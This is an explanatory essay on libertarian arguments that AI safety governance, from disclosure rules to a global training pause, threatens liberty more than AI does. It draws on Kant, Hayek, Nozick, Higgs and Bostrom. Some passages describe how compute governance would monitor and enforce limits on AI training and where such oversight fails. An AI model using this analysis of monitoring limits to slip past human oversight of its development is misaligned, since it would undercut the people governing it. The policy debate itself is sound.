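# Libertarian arguments that AI safety governance is a greater threat than AI

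## The claim, the people who make it and the rules they oppose

AI safety governance means the laws, treaties and oversight that aim to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It ranges from rules that make companies publish their safety tests to proposals for a worldwide halt to training stronger systems. Some investors and technologists, most of them American and many libertarian in outlook, argue that this governance is a greater threat than AI. They expect the attempt to control AI everywhere to end in mass surveillance or in a world government that can enforce its rules on every country, and they doubt that anyone could remove such a government.

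Libertarians put individual liberty and property first in politics and would let the state use force for only a few purposes, chiefly to stop violence, theft and fraud. Many of their opponents in this dispute have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have long funded research on the risks of AI. These opponents most fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A permanent tyranny would also count as an existential catastrophe, so the two camps can at least compare their fears on the same scale.

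### The ladder of measures

The disputed measures, roughly from least to most restrictive, are disclosure, outside audits, licensing, chip tracking and a global pause. Disclosure requires a developer to publish its safety plans and test results and to report serious incidents. In an outside audit, people the developer does not employ check what it has disclosed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a measure in the US House of Representatives that would require both. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model, much as a drug company needs its regulator's approval. With chip tracking, an authority records who holds the specialised hardware that AI needs and perhaps what they do with it. A global pause would be a treaty that enforces a halt or limit on training more capable AI, with some means of checking that every country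 complies.

Most of these rules would bind only the developers of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability of their time. This is true even of a pause. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a 2023 debate among people worried about AI. They disagreed about whether a pause was possible or wise, but they had a rough picture of a successful one. Governments would ban models trained with more than some amount of computing power, for example more than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They would leave smaller models unrestricted or put them under an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed something similar at a New York conference in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks wants an indefinite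 pause on the biggest training runs, with exemptions for narrow systems such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models.

Licensing, chip tracking and a pause all depend on something that inspectors can find and count. Most planners choose compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, measured in operations or in numbers of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for this choice. First, large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of chips in one big data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. Second, governments can keep chips from a buyer because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Third, inspectors can measure computing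 power and verify reports of it. Fourth, a few firms dominate the key steps of chipmaking, including design, fabrication and the lithography that prints the finest circuits.

Compute governance is control of AI through this hardware. Sastry and colleagues consider mechanisms ranging from compulsory reports of training compute, to an international registry of chips, to controls inside the hardware that would let an authority enforce limits remotely. The paper's nineteen authors disagreed about which of these, if any, would be desirable. They also listed threats to privacy and the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. The people who design these rules are therefore familiar with the libertarian worry, but the two camps disagree about whether such safeguards would hold once the controls existed.

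### The claim in five steps

Different speakers put the case in different ways, and some of them make only part of it. In full it runs like this:

1. Preventing a catastrophe means stopping dangerous AI everywhere, because a single developer out of reach could cause one.
2. Stopping it everywhere takes worldwide monitoring, and an authority strong enough to enforce the ban on any country.
3. No rival, court or electorate could check an authority with that reach, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad.
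4. Its rule might therefore last for ever, as a permanent totalitarianism: a regime with total control over its subjects that no revolt, rival or reform can end.
5. AI's own danger is smaller than this, or much less certain.

Many safety advocates accept that dangerous AI must be stopped everywhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wants a ban without exempt countries for that reason. The two sides disagree about the monitoring this would require. The argument that monitoring leads to unchecked power depends on watching nearly every computer and the people who use it, not just large data centres. Advocates of a pause point out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without this having led to global totalitarianism. Their opponents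 can answer that a determined group may one day need far less hardware than a data centre. Sastry and colleagues themselves name progress in algorithms and chips as a limit on what compute governance can do.

The argument also depends heavily on what libertarians call exit, the ability of people, money or firms to leave a jurisdiction whose rules they reject. On this view, bad national laws are tolerable partly because people and companies can go elsewhere, and partly because the success of other countries reveals the mistake. If a rule applies everywhere, people can't move away from it and there is no country without it to serve as a comparison.

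Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it unlikely that a halted AI industry would stay halted for an extremely long time, and considers the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of regulating too little. This is a good answer to the fear of permanently losing the technology, but a weaker one to the fear of tyranny, since the authority that enforced a pause could outlast it and use its powers for other purposes.

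Without the last step, the other four show only that safety would require terrible sacrifices, and a person who expected AI to kill everyone might still accept them. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that concern about AI "is becoming a panic". Doubts about extreme risk don't require any libertarian premise. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives scholarly grounds for such doubts. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that AI is something like a separate species.

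Even so, comparing the two dangers directly is a little too crude, because the case for any given rule depends on how much catastrophic risk it removes and how much risk of tyranny it adds. Someone who thinks AI is by far the greater danger could still reject a measure that did little to reduce it, and someone who dreads world government more than anything could see no harm in a law on incident reports.

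### Three versions of the argument

The five steps form what can be called the necessity argument, which holds that preventing dangerous AI requires total surveillance and global enforcement. Its most prominent proponent is Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Thiel, in closed lectures on the Antichrist in the autumn of 2026, treated AI regulation as a path towards "one world government". Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, reached a similar conclusion without appealing to theology. On a conference panel with Hendrycks, Hodak replied that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's report.

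This claim is logically very strong because it holds only if no workable ban could do with less. One credible design for a limited, verifiable pause would defeat it. It is also narrow, applying only to a global pause and to chip tracking where that is used to enforce one. It doesn't apply to disclosure or audits, because a country can require safety reports from its own companies without monitoring anyone else's. Much of what safety groups ask for is of this kind. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organisations named binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits as their minimum.

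The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to establish existential risk as a subject of study, and is a main source of the case for taking AI's dangers seriously. He has also argued that if some future technology made mass destruction easy enough, civilisation might need pervasive surveillance and effective global governance to survive. Thiel's side can quote that as an admission. But Bostrom's argument is conditional, and the two sides dispute whether AI meets the condition.

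The ratchet argument is more modest but applies more widely. Its proponents hold that limited emergency powers grow and that governments do not give them back. The argument does not require any measure to be tyrannical when it passes. In their account, an office that begins by collecting reports acquires staff and a budget, then a power to refuse licences, then a registry of chips. The argument applies to every level of regulation, but more strongly to a standing power to switch off hardware than to a duty to publish a document, because the power gives a later government much more to build on. Since the claim is about a tendency, the restraint or overreach of a single agency would not settle it. Testing it requires knowing how often powers of this sort have grown, and what stopped them when they did not.

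The capture argument is that safety rules hand control of AI to the state and a few large companies, and it need not involve world government. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is a leading proponent. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policies the "#1 threat" to technology startups. Sacks, another leading proponent, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still chairs the president's council of science advisers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop seeking an approval process that would displace product liability.

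This version of the argument applies mainly to the middle and lower part of the ladder, especially audits and licensing. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, argues that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can afford and a startup cannot, and that Anthropic would pass an approval process based on model size while startups would fail. Erickson says Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column, so it is more useful as a statement of the view than as evidence for it. The point about size is also doubtful as stated, because a threshold exempts every startup whose models fall below it and burdens only those that try to compete at the frontier. Erickson thinks Meta has the most to lose, because it publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run or alter.

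The capture argument could also apply to a pause if developers could go on selling their existing models, as Hendrycks proposes. Although a company gains little from a rule that forbids its next product, the pause would protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

People who are not libertarians also worry about regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and observes that the company now proposing a slowdown is the one currently winning the race. But Karpf also thinks that a handful of unconstrained companies racing for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and looks to regulation to change their incentives. Capture alone does not show that governance is worse than AI, because a cartel, though bad, is not an existential catastrophe. To support the larger claim, its proponents must also argue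 that control of such a powerful technology by a government and a few firms could itself become a tyranny.

### Why the dispute is live in December 2026

Until September 2026, these arguments concerned proposals with little chance of adoption. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but makes sense now that AI is helping to build its successors. The plan would not halt training, but its last stage is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, which is where Thiel's fears begin. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters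 too, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia as a dissenter. President Trump dismissed the premise as a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*.

Congress has moved in the same direction. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in mid-September senators expected none of the pending AI bills to advance, including Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. None has become law since, but the drafts have grown more serious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were under consideration on December 4. One would create a licensing regime, and another would let a regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hendrycks says that politicians in Washington can now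 discuss a pause openly.

Safety advocates disagree about how to achieve a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause but opposes a strategy that relies mainly on persuading individual companies to stop unilaterally. This difference matters to critics of world government because a company can stop voluntarily without a global enforcer, whereas a pause that binds everyone needs at least some form of one.

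Several kinds of evidence bear on who is right. Political theory can show whether the five steps follow from one another and how one might weigh extinction against permanent tyranny, but it can't be used to estimate how likely either is. The texts of bills, treaties and slowdown plans show what their supporters would monitor and forbid, but they are a poor guide to what an agency would do with its powers twenty years later. The most telling evidence on the necessity argument comes from engineering, and concerns how small a computer an inspector would have to find and how quickly that size is shrinking. The natural test of the ratchet argument is the history of arms treaties, regulators and national emergencies, though none of those cases involved a technology quite like AI. The most direct evidence is what governments have done with their power over AI since 2023, and what AI systems have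 done in that time, but it covers the shortest period.

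## Libertarian political philosophy on world government, state growth and risk

Libertarians who oppose AI safety governance can draw on Immanuel Kant, who was not a libertarian but warned against a world state long before AI existed, and on twentieth-century economists who distrusted planners and regulators. But libertarian philosophy also includes a theory of when people may use force to stop someone from endangering them, and that theory is much more favorable to restrictions on AI.

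### World government and exit

Kant wrote *Toward Perpetual Peace* in the 1790s as a plan for ending war. He argues that independent states live in a state of nature, without common law. Each state judges its own case, so a peace treaty ends one war without removing the cause of war. Kant holds that individuals in a state of nature ought to leave it. A neighbour who lives under no law threatens them even before he does anything, so they may compel him to accept a common law or move away. By analogy, states should give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state that would eventually include every nation. Kant calls this correct in theory, but states refuse it, and others may not force them because they already have constitutions of their own. He therefore settles for a league that averts war and leaves its members' powers intact, though it may always break down.

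Later in the essay, Kant warns against world government. He argues that separate states, even in danger of war, are better than a universal monarchy created by one power absorbing the rest, because laws weaken as a government's territory grows. The result is a "soulless despotism", which he says destroys the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy. Kant thinks a sound peace rests on a balance between vigorous competitors, whereas despotism brings peace by weakening everyone, in what he calls the graveyard of freedom.

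Kant's warning gives the libertarian case only limited support. He was warning about a monarchy that absorbs other states, and he defines despotism as rule in which the same power makes the laws and carries them out. A world federation with a separate legislature and executive would not be despotic by that definition. Kant also expected the universal monarchy to fall apart, while the necessity argument depends on it lasting forever. Anyone who cites Kant's warning and also claims that a world government would be permanent must explain why laws would no longer weaken with distance. Cheap automated surveillance is an obvious explanation, but then part of the danger would come from AI itself.

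Friedrich Hayek, the economist usually cited against central planning, defends a limited kind of international government in the chapter on international order in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He rejects a return to unfettered national sovereignty in economic matters, because it would set states against one another, but he also rejects an international body that tells nations how to use their resources. He wants a political authority above the nations with mainly negative powers. It must be able to forbid a state from harming its neighbours and have the force to back this up, since international law is ineffective without enforcement. He favours a federation, in which the centre holds a few strictly defined powers and the members keep the rest, so that each level limits the other.

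A body that could only forbid dangerous training runs would fit this description fairly well, but one that decided which research deserved chips would not. Hayek also required that the authority be unable to use its power for any other purpose, even if this sometimes blocked good uses, and that condition is hard to meet. A worldwide register of chips might fail it, because a government that knows where computing happens can use the knowledge for much besides safety. Hayek also blamed the weakness of the League of Nations on the attempt to make it worldwide, and would have started with a smaller and stronger union in Western Europe. That advice is hard to reconcile with a pause that has to bind every country.

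In the same chapter, Hayek warned that the measures needed to make war altogether impossible might be worse than war. This closely resembles the claim that AI safety governance is a greater threat than AI. But he was writing before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, about wars that most of humanity survives, and he gave no argument there for applying the remark to a danger that might kill everyone.

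Later libertarians have drawn a simpler lesson from the chapter. *The International Road to Serfdom* (2017), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian organisation, traces the danger of a global governing body to the loss of rival sovereign states that check one another. The exit argument turns this into a theory of what restrains rulers. If B is the burden a government imposes, B* the burden in the best alternative country and C the cost of moving, a person who is free to leave stays only while

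B ≤ B* + C.

Competition between countries reduces the burdens people would face abroad, and cheap travel makes leaving easier, so a ruler who wants to keep people and their money must moderate his demands. Under a world government, people have nowhere else to go, and only revolt or domestic politics limits those demands. Thiel makes this point about taxes, but it applies to any rule.

Even now, exit offers limited protection. It helps only people who can move and whom another country will admit, and Kant granted strangers a right to visit but no right to settle. More seriously, exit protects people against their own government, not against dangers from elsewhere. People can move away from a factory with lax safety rules, but not from a catastrophe that kills everyone. A country that attracts AI companies by letting them take such risks imposes most of the risk on other countries, and the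 inequality leaves out the risk to them.

### Why governments grow

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, gave the ratchet argument its classic form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of the growth of the US federal government. He divides an episode into five stages. Government grows at its ordinary rate until a crisis makes it expand suddenly. It stays at the new size for a time, then shrinks when the crisis passes. Ordinary growth then resumes, but from a higher level than the government would have reached without the crisis. Because the theory expects government to shrink after a crisis, large cuts after a war do not refute it. Testing the theory requires a comparison with how government would have grown without the crisis, which nobody can observe directly.

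Higgs cares more about the scope of government, the range of economic decisions over which it has effective authority, than about its spending. Hiring more soldiers at market wages makes a government bigger without giving it the sort of power it gains by conscripting them. In an emergency the public demands action and tolerates little debate, so officials are unusually free to follow their own views. If they taxed people enough to buy everything they needed on the open market, the cost would be obvious and support might collapse. Conscription, price controls and orders about scarce materials impose much of the same cost on people without it appearing in their taxes.

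The powers do not return fully to their earlier level, partly because new agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, and partly because courts have approved measures they would once have struck down. Higgs thinks changes in belief matter more. People who feared controls notice that elections go on as before and conclude that the warnings were overdone. Officials learn to run the controls more smoothly, and some citizens build careers around them. He accepts that opponents may also learn from the experience and campaign harder, and leaves the question of which effect has been stronger to historical research.

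Restrictions on AI fit the account of hidden costs. A ban on large training runs costs the treasury very little, and the government does not have to compensate anyone for inventions that the ban prevents. But if governments gain their lasting powers in crises, an AI disaster would give them a strong opportunity to gain more, and officials would act in haste. A libertarian who accepts Higgs's account therefore has a reason to favour modest rules in advance, provided they make a disaster less likely.

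Public choice theory explains regulation in quieter times. It applies the methods of economics to politics and assumes that people in government are about as self-interested as people in business. A rule that greatly benefits a few firms and slightly harms each of millions of customers tends to survive, since the firms have good reason to lobby and no customer has enough at stake to resist. Economists call it rent seeking when a firm gains by getting rules changed in its favour instead of by offering people something they want.

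Bruce Yandle turned these ideas into a theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He found that many regulators already knew the economics he had planned to teach them, and that some companies were afraid of losing the costly rules that bound them. Yandle concluded that regulators try to minimise their own difficulties, such as making mistakes, enforcing complicated rules and annoying legislators, while industry wants protection from competition and technological change. The theory takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which gives the laws a public justification that bootleggers could never offer. The bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, benefit from a day without legal competitors. Andreessen has since applied the phrase to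 AI.

This theory explains why laws pass, but it cannot settle whether the Baptists are right about drink. Nor does it favour deregulation. Yandle observed that regulation relieves some people and burdens others. Removing it does the same, and a company that profits from the absence of a rule can also find sincere allies. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), another economist compared the theory with experience in several US administrations and found the phenomenon universal. If so, its presence in AI policy is no special reason to oppose AI policy. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude".

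Yandle was also less pessimistic than Higgs about whether regulation is permanent. He thought full deregulation was rare because existing rules come from a political bargain that was hard to reach. But the bargain can break down when technology, population or prices change, as when microwave and satellite links weakened the case for AT&T's telephone monopoly. AI changes much faster than telephony did, and a rule that protects a leading company this year may hamper it in a few years. This offers some reassurance to people who fear a lasting cartel, but less to those who fear a security agency, because an agency has no competitors to lose business to.

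### What regulators cannot know

Hayek argued that even honest central planners would lack the knowledge to allocate resources well. He made this case most fully in the essays in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1999) presents as a dissent from the postwar enthusiasm for wider government. The best use of steel or labour depends on facts scattered among millions of people, such as which machine is idle or which customer would accept a substitute. Much of this knowledge is practical and short-lived, and never reaches a statistical office. Prices let people act on it without anyone collecting it. When steel runs short, its price rises and users economise without knowing the cause. A planner who replaces prices with orders must decide with less knowledge than the people he directs have between them. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek also argued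 that a planned system cannot be limited to tasks on which people agree, because it needs agreement on everything before it can act at all.

This argument appeals to opponents of AI regulation because nobody yet knows the best uses of the technology, and competing firms discover them by trial. A regulator has to specify a threshold or an approved method, which the next design may make pointless. Yandle gives an example from the petrochemical industry, where regulators required plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although managers with a target for the whole plant could have achieved the same reduction at much lower cost.

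But that example is an argument for letting firms choose how to meet the results regulators set, not an argument against limiting emissions. A frontier AI company also isn't much like an economy of millions of buyers and sellers. Much of the knowledge that matters for safety sits inside a few firms, and a disclosure rule would spread it more widely. Prices also reflect only the costs that somebody pays. Developers aren't charged for any risk of catastrophe that a training run adds, so the market price of computing doesn't reflect that risk. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about such risks because people may not survive the errors.

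### When libertarians allow force against risk

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism. Nozick accepts only a minimal state, which protects life, liberty, property and contract and does nothing more, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. He pictures a person's rights as a boundary that others may not ordinarily cross without consent. In the fourth chapter, he considers when others may forbid acts that might cross it, such as running a dangerous factory.

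Nozick objects to permitting every boundary crossing so long as the person responsible pays for the damage, mainly because people would live in fear. They would dread a broken arm even if they knew they would be more than fully compensated for it. If a society allowed arm-breaking for a fee, everyone would be afraid, but attackers would pay only the people whose arms they broke. Some injuries are also beyond compensation, and some attackers could not afford to pay it. But a ban on every crossing without consent would expose people to punishment for accidents and rule out valuable acts for which nobody could obtain consent in advance.

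A line somewhere between these extremes is hard to find. Nozick considers the rule that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm, the probability p multiplied by the size of the harm H, reaches a fixed value v:

p × H ≥ v.

The natural-rights tradition, however, holds that stealing a penny violates a person's rights. Suppose that v is a penny and, purely for illustration, that a death counts as a harm of $1 million. Any act with a chance of one in a hundred million of killing someone would then violate that person's rights, and a great deal of ordinary life might be forbidden. If v is higher, the theory must explain why a stolen penny counts when a larger expected harm does not. Nozick knew of no satisfactory solution. He set out three ways of treating a risky act:

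1. Forbid it and punish it, even if it turns out to harm no one.
2. Permit it if the person responsible compensates those it actually harms.
3. Permit it if the person responsible compensates everyone who runs the risk.

He also asked what the people who forbid an act owe to the person they restrict. An epileptic might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. If others stop him from driving for their own safety, Nozick argued, they should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is a normal part of nearly everyone's life. But he thought people owe no compensation to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from running a very dangerous process near their homes.

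### A firm that puts everyone at risk

Suppose a company's project has a 1% chance of killing each person on Earth, and nobody has consented. With eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. If the risks were independent, as with a weak poison, about 80 million people would almost certainly die. If they were perfectly correlated, there would be a 99% chance that nobody died and a 1% chance that everybody did. People who fear extinction from AI are worried about something like the correlated risk.

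Compensation after the event fails for both kinds of risk. At $1 million a death, the independent risks would produce a bill of $80 trillion, well over half of annual world output. With the correlated risk, either the company would owe nothing or nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Nozick suggests that people could benefit during their lives from compensation for their own deaths by selling the right to collect it, but no investor would buy a right that pays out only when everyone is dead.

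The company could instead pay everyone beforehand. At the same price it would owe each person $10,000, again $80 trillion in total, and some people would refuse any amount. The objection from fear also applies, since a publicly known 1% chance of death would frighten almost anyone. On Nozick's premises, then, others may forbid the project, and they owe the company no compensation because the project is more like the dangerous factory than the epileptic's driving.

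Those premises give less support to widespread monitoring. Using a computer is now at least as normal as driving was in 1974. If a pause required inspectors to restrict hobbyists and small firms because their machines might be dangerous, those people would be in the epileptic's position and could claim compensation. Nozick admits that much depends on how one describes an act, since using a dangerous process can also be described as earning a living. A frontier company would almost certainly describe its project as ordinary software development.

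The case is also unusually simple because one company creates all the risk. If ten companies each created an independent risk of 0.1%, the total would be almost the same (1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996). Nozick thought that banning every act in such a group would be too strict when some could safely go ahead. But he saw that choosing which to allow seems to require a central body, which people without a state do not have.

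Jason Brennan, another libertarian philosopher, offers a principle for risks that many people create together. In *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2016), he imagines ten marksmen about to shoot a child, with bullets that will all strike at once and would each be fatal. An eleventh marksman would make no difference to the child, yet it seems wrong to join in, and others may surely use force to prevent it. Brennan infers a "clean hands principle", which says that people have a duty not to take part in a collective activity that harms others, even if their own contribution is negligible, and that the state may sometimes enforce this duty. He extends the duty to activities that impose unacceptable risks, and concludes that the state may require vaccination. To distinguish unacceptable risks from those of ordinary driving, he borrows a test from the philosopher Sven Hansson, under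 which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

*Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018) disputes the inference. Each marksman's shot is enough to kill, so a libertarian can condemn each marksman individually without a principle about groups, whereas no single vaccine refusal is enough to cause an outbreak. It accepts the clean hands principle only in a narrower form, which allows the state to use force when the group comes close to endangering others but requires the state to stop once it has removed the danger.

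The company in the example violates both principles, because its project is sufficient to create the risk. The principles may give different results for a researcher who publishes a useful method, or a developer who releases an open-weight model that others could build on. The narrower form of the principle would allow the state to restrict such people only while the collective danger lasted, but Higgs's theory is that governments keep some of their emergency powers after an emergency ends. The company might even pass Hansson's test. If its project would cure most diseases and everyone shared the benefit, some people would gladly accept a 1% risk, and others would not.

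Brennan takes public choice seriously as an objection to his own view, because officials might use power over medicine to reward their friends. He proposes starting compulsory vaccination programmes small and expanding them only if government failures prove tolerable. He found no studies showing serious rent seeking in compulsory vaccination. AI regulation lacks a comparably long record that could offer similar reassurance.

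Other libertarians reject the whole approach. Murray Rothbard, the economist who led the movement's anarchist wing, objected that once people may use force because they fear someone's risky activities, "any tyranny becomes justified". Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, defends a tighter version of this objection. A strict natural-rights theorist holds that only consent permits a boundary crossing. A more moderate one also permits a crossing when consent is impossible, when catastrophe is imminent or when it prevents another crossing. Nozick goes further and allows force against conduct that is risky but not aggressive. Warren thinks this blurs the difference between a robber who tries to enter a house and a group of known robbers who meet for pizza.

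On Warren's view, an aggressive act triggers the right of self-defence, but it is far from obvious that training a model is aggressive. The company in the example means no harm. Warren would allow someone to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but concedes that a rule about aggressive acts does not clearly cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. A frontier training run is much more like a dangerous experiment than a robbery, so the theory is least helpful in the case at issue. A strict theorist might also decide that imposing a 1% risk of death is itself a boundary crossing, and therefore a violation of rights that the company could not make permissible with any amount of compensation.

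The example stipulates the 1%, but nobody can measure the probability with AI, so the disagreement among libertarians is much harder to settle. Nozick imagines the minimal state growing out of a private protection agency that comes to dominate its area. He lets this agency forbid outsiders from enforcing justice against its clients by methods whose reliability it knows too little about. Warren objects that this power covers unknown risks as well as known ones, and sympathises with Rothbard's fear that it has no limit. Letting regulators act on ignorance would allow them to forbid almost any new technology, but making them wait for a measured probability would leave them unable to prevent a catastrophe that has no precedent.

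Nozick's story about the agency poses another problem for libertarian opponents of world government. The agency becomes a state by forbidding outsiders to use risky methods against its clients and offering the outsiders its protection in return. A powerful alliance could use similar reasoning to forbid foreign AI developers' most dangerous projects and offer the developers access to safer models as compensation. Rothbard could reject this reasoning because he rejected the minimal state as well. A libertarian who accepts the minimal state on Nozick's grounds needs some other reason not to apply the same reasoning across borders, and the most promising one is the exit argument.

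## Thought experiments that weigh extinction against permanent tyranny

People can leave a government only if there is another to move to, but separate governments may be unable to stop a danger that crosses every border. In one essay, Nick Bostrom imagines technologies that could devastate civilisation unless governments gained much greater powers. By contrast, an essay by the economist Bryan Caplan explains how a world government might become a permanent tyranny.

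### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* identifies an early version of the idea in Bertrand Russell's 1945 House of Lords speech on the atomic bomb.

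Bostrom's main example is also nuclear. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have required explaining the danger. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the excluded physicists would have tried to guess why, and some would have succeeded. After losing a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informants, raided homes and executed people for possessing the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build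 a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features of the present world:

1. States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone opposes.
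2. Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold there because he thinks such a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. But it would be far short of extinction, and survivors might recover in a century or two, so a permanent tyranny could easily be worse. Bostrom also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, and only that version bears directly on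 the choice between tyranny and extinction.

### Where AI fits

Bostrom divides vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first survives |
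| 2b | Very many people gain from an act that does slight harm, and the harm adds up to devastation | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated developers go ahead because they expect it to do more good than harm | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter |

He places a race to build superintelligent AI in Type 2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who will take greater risks. He proposes global governance as the remedy for dangers of this type. He doubts that watching private citizens would help, and he thinks stronger domestic policing could make conflict between states worse, as the modern state's powers of taxation and conscription did.

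Bostrom's paper gives the necessity argument less support than its critics and admirers tend to assume. If dangerous AI requires a data centre that only a few companies and governments can afford, his reasoning supports a treaty that binds those few, with inspectors to check compliance. If a small group could train dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, AI would be like his "easy nukes", and his case for universal surveillance would apply. A system that its developers wrongly believed to be safe would be a Type 0 case, where a treaty might not help because regulators could make the same mistake.

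### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks stopping all technological development is hardly realistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but this is not enough if protection remains much harder than destruction.

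Changing motives also does little against Type 1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause a disaster. A new weapon might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of about four orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the group matters only within a band of log₁₀2, or about 0.3, orders of magnitude, which is 7.5% of the range.

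That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with what he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, which continuously uploads encrypted video and sound from cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse.

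Bostrom writes that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, a government could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. He adds that at this price the system would probably save money overall, because governments could spend less on police, courts and prisons. He does not estimate what it would have cost in 2019.

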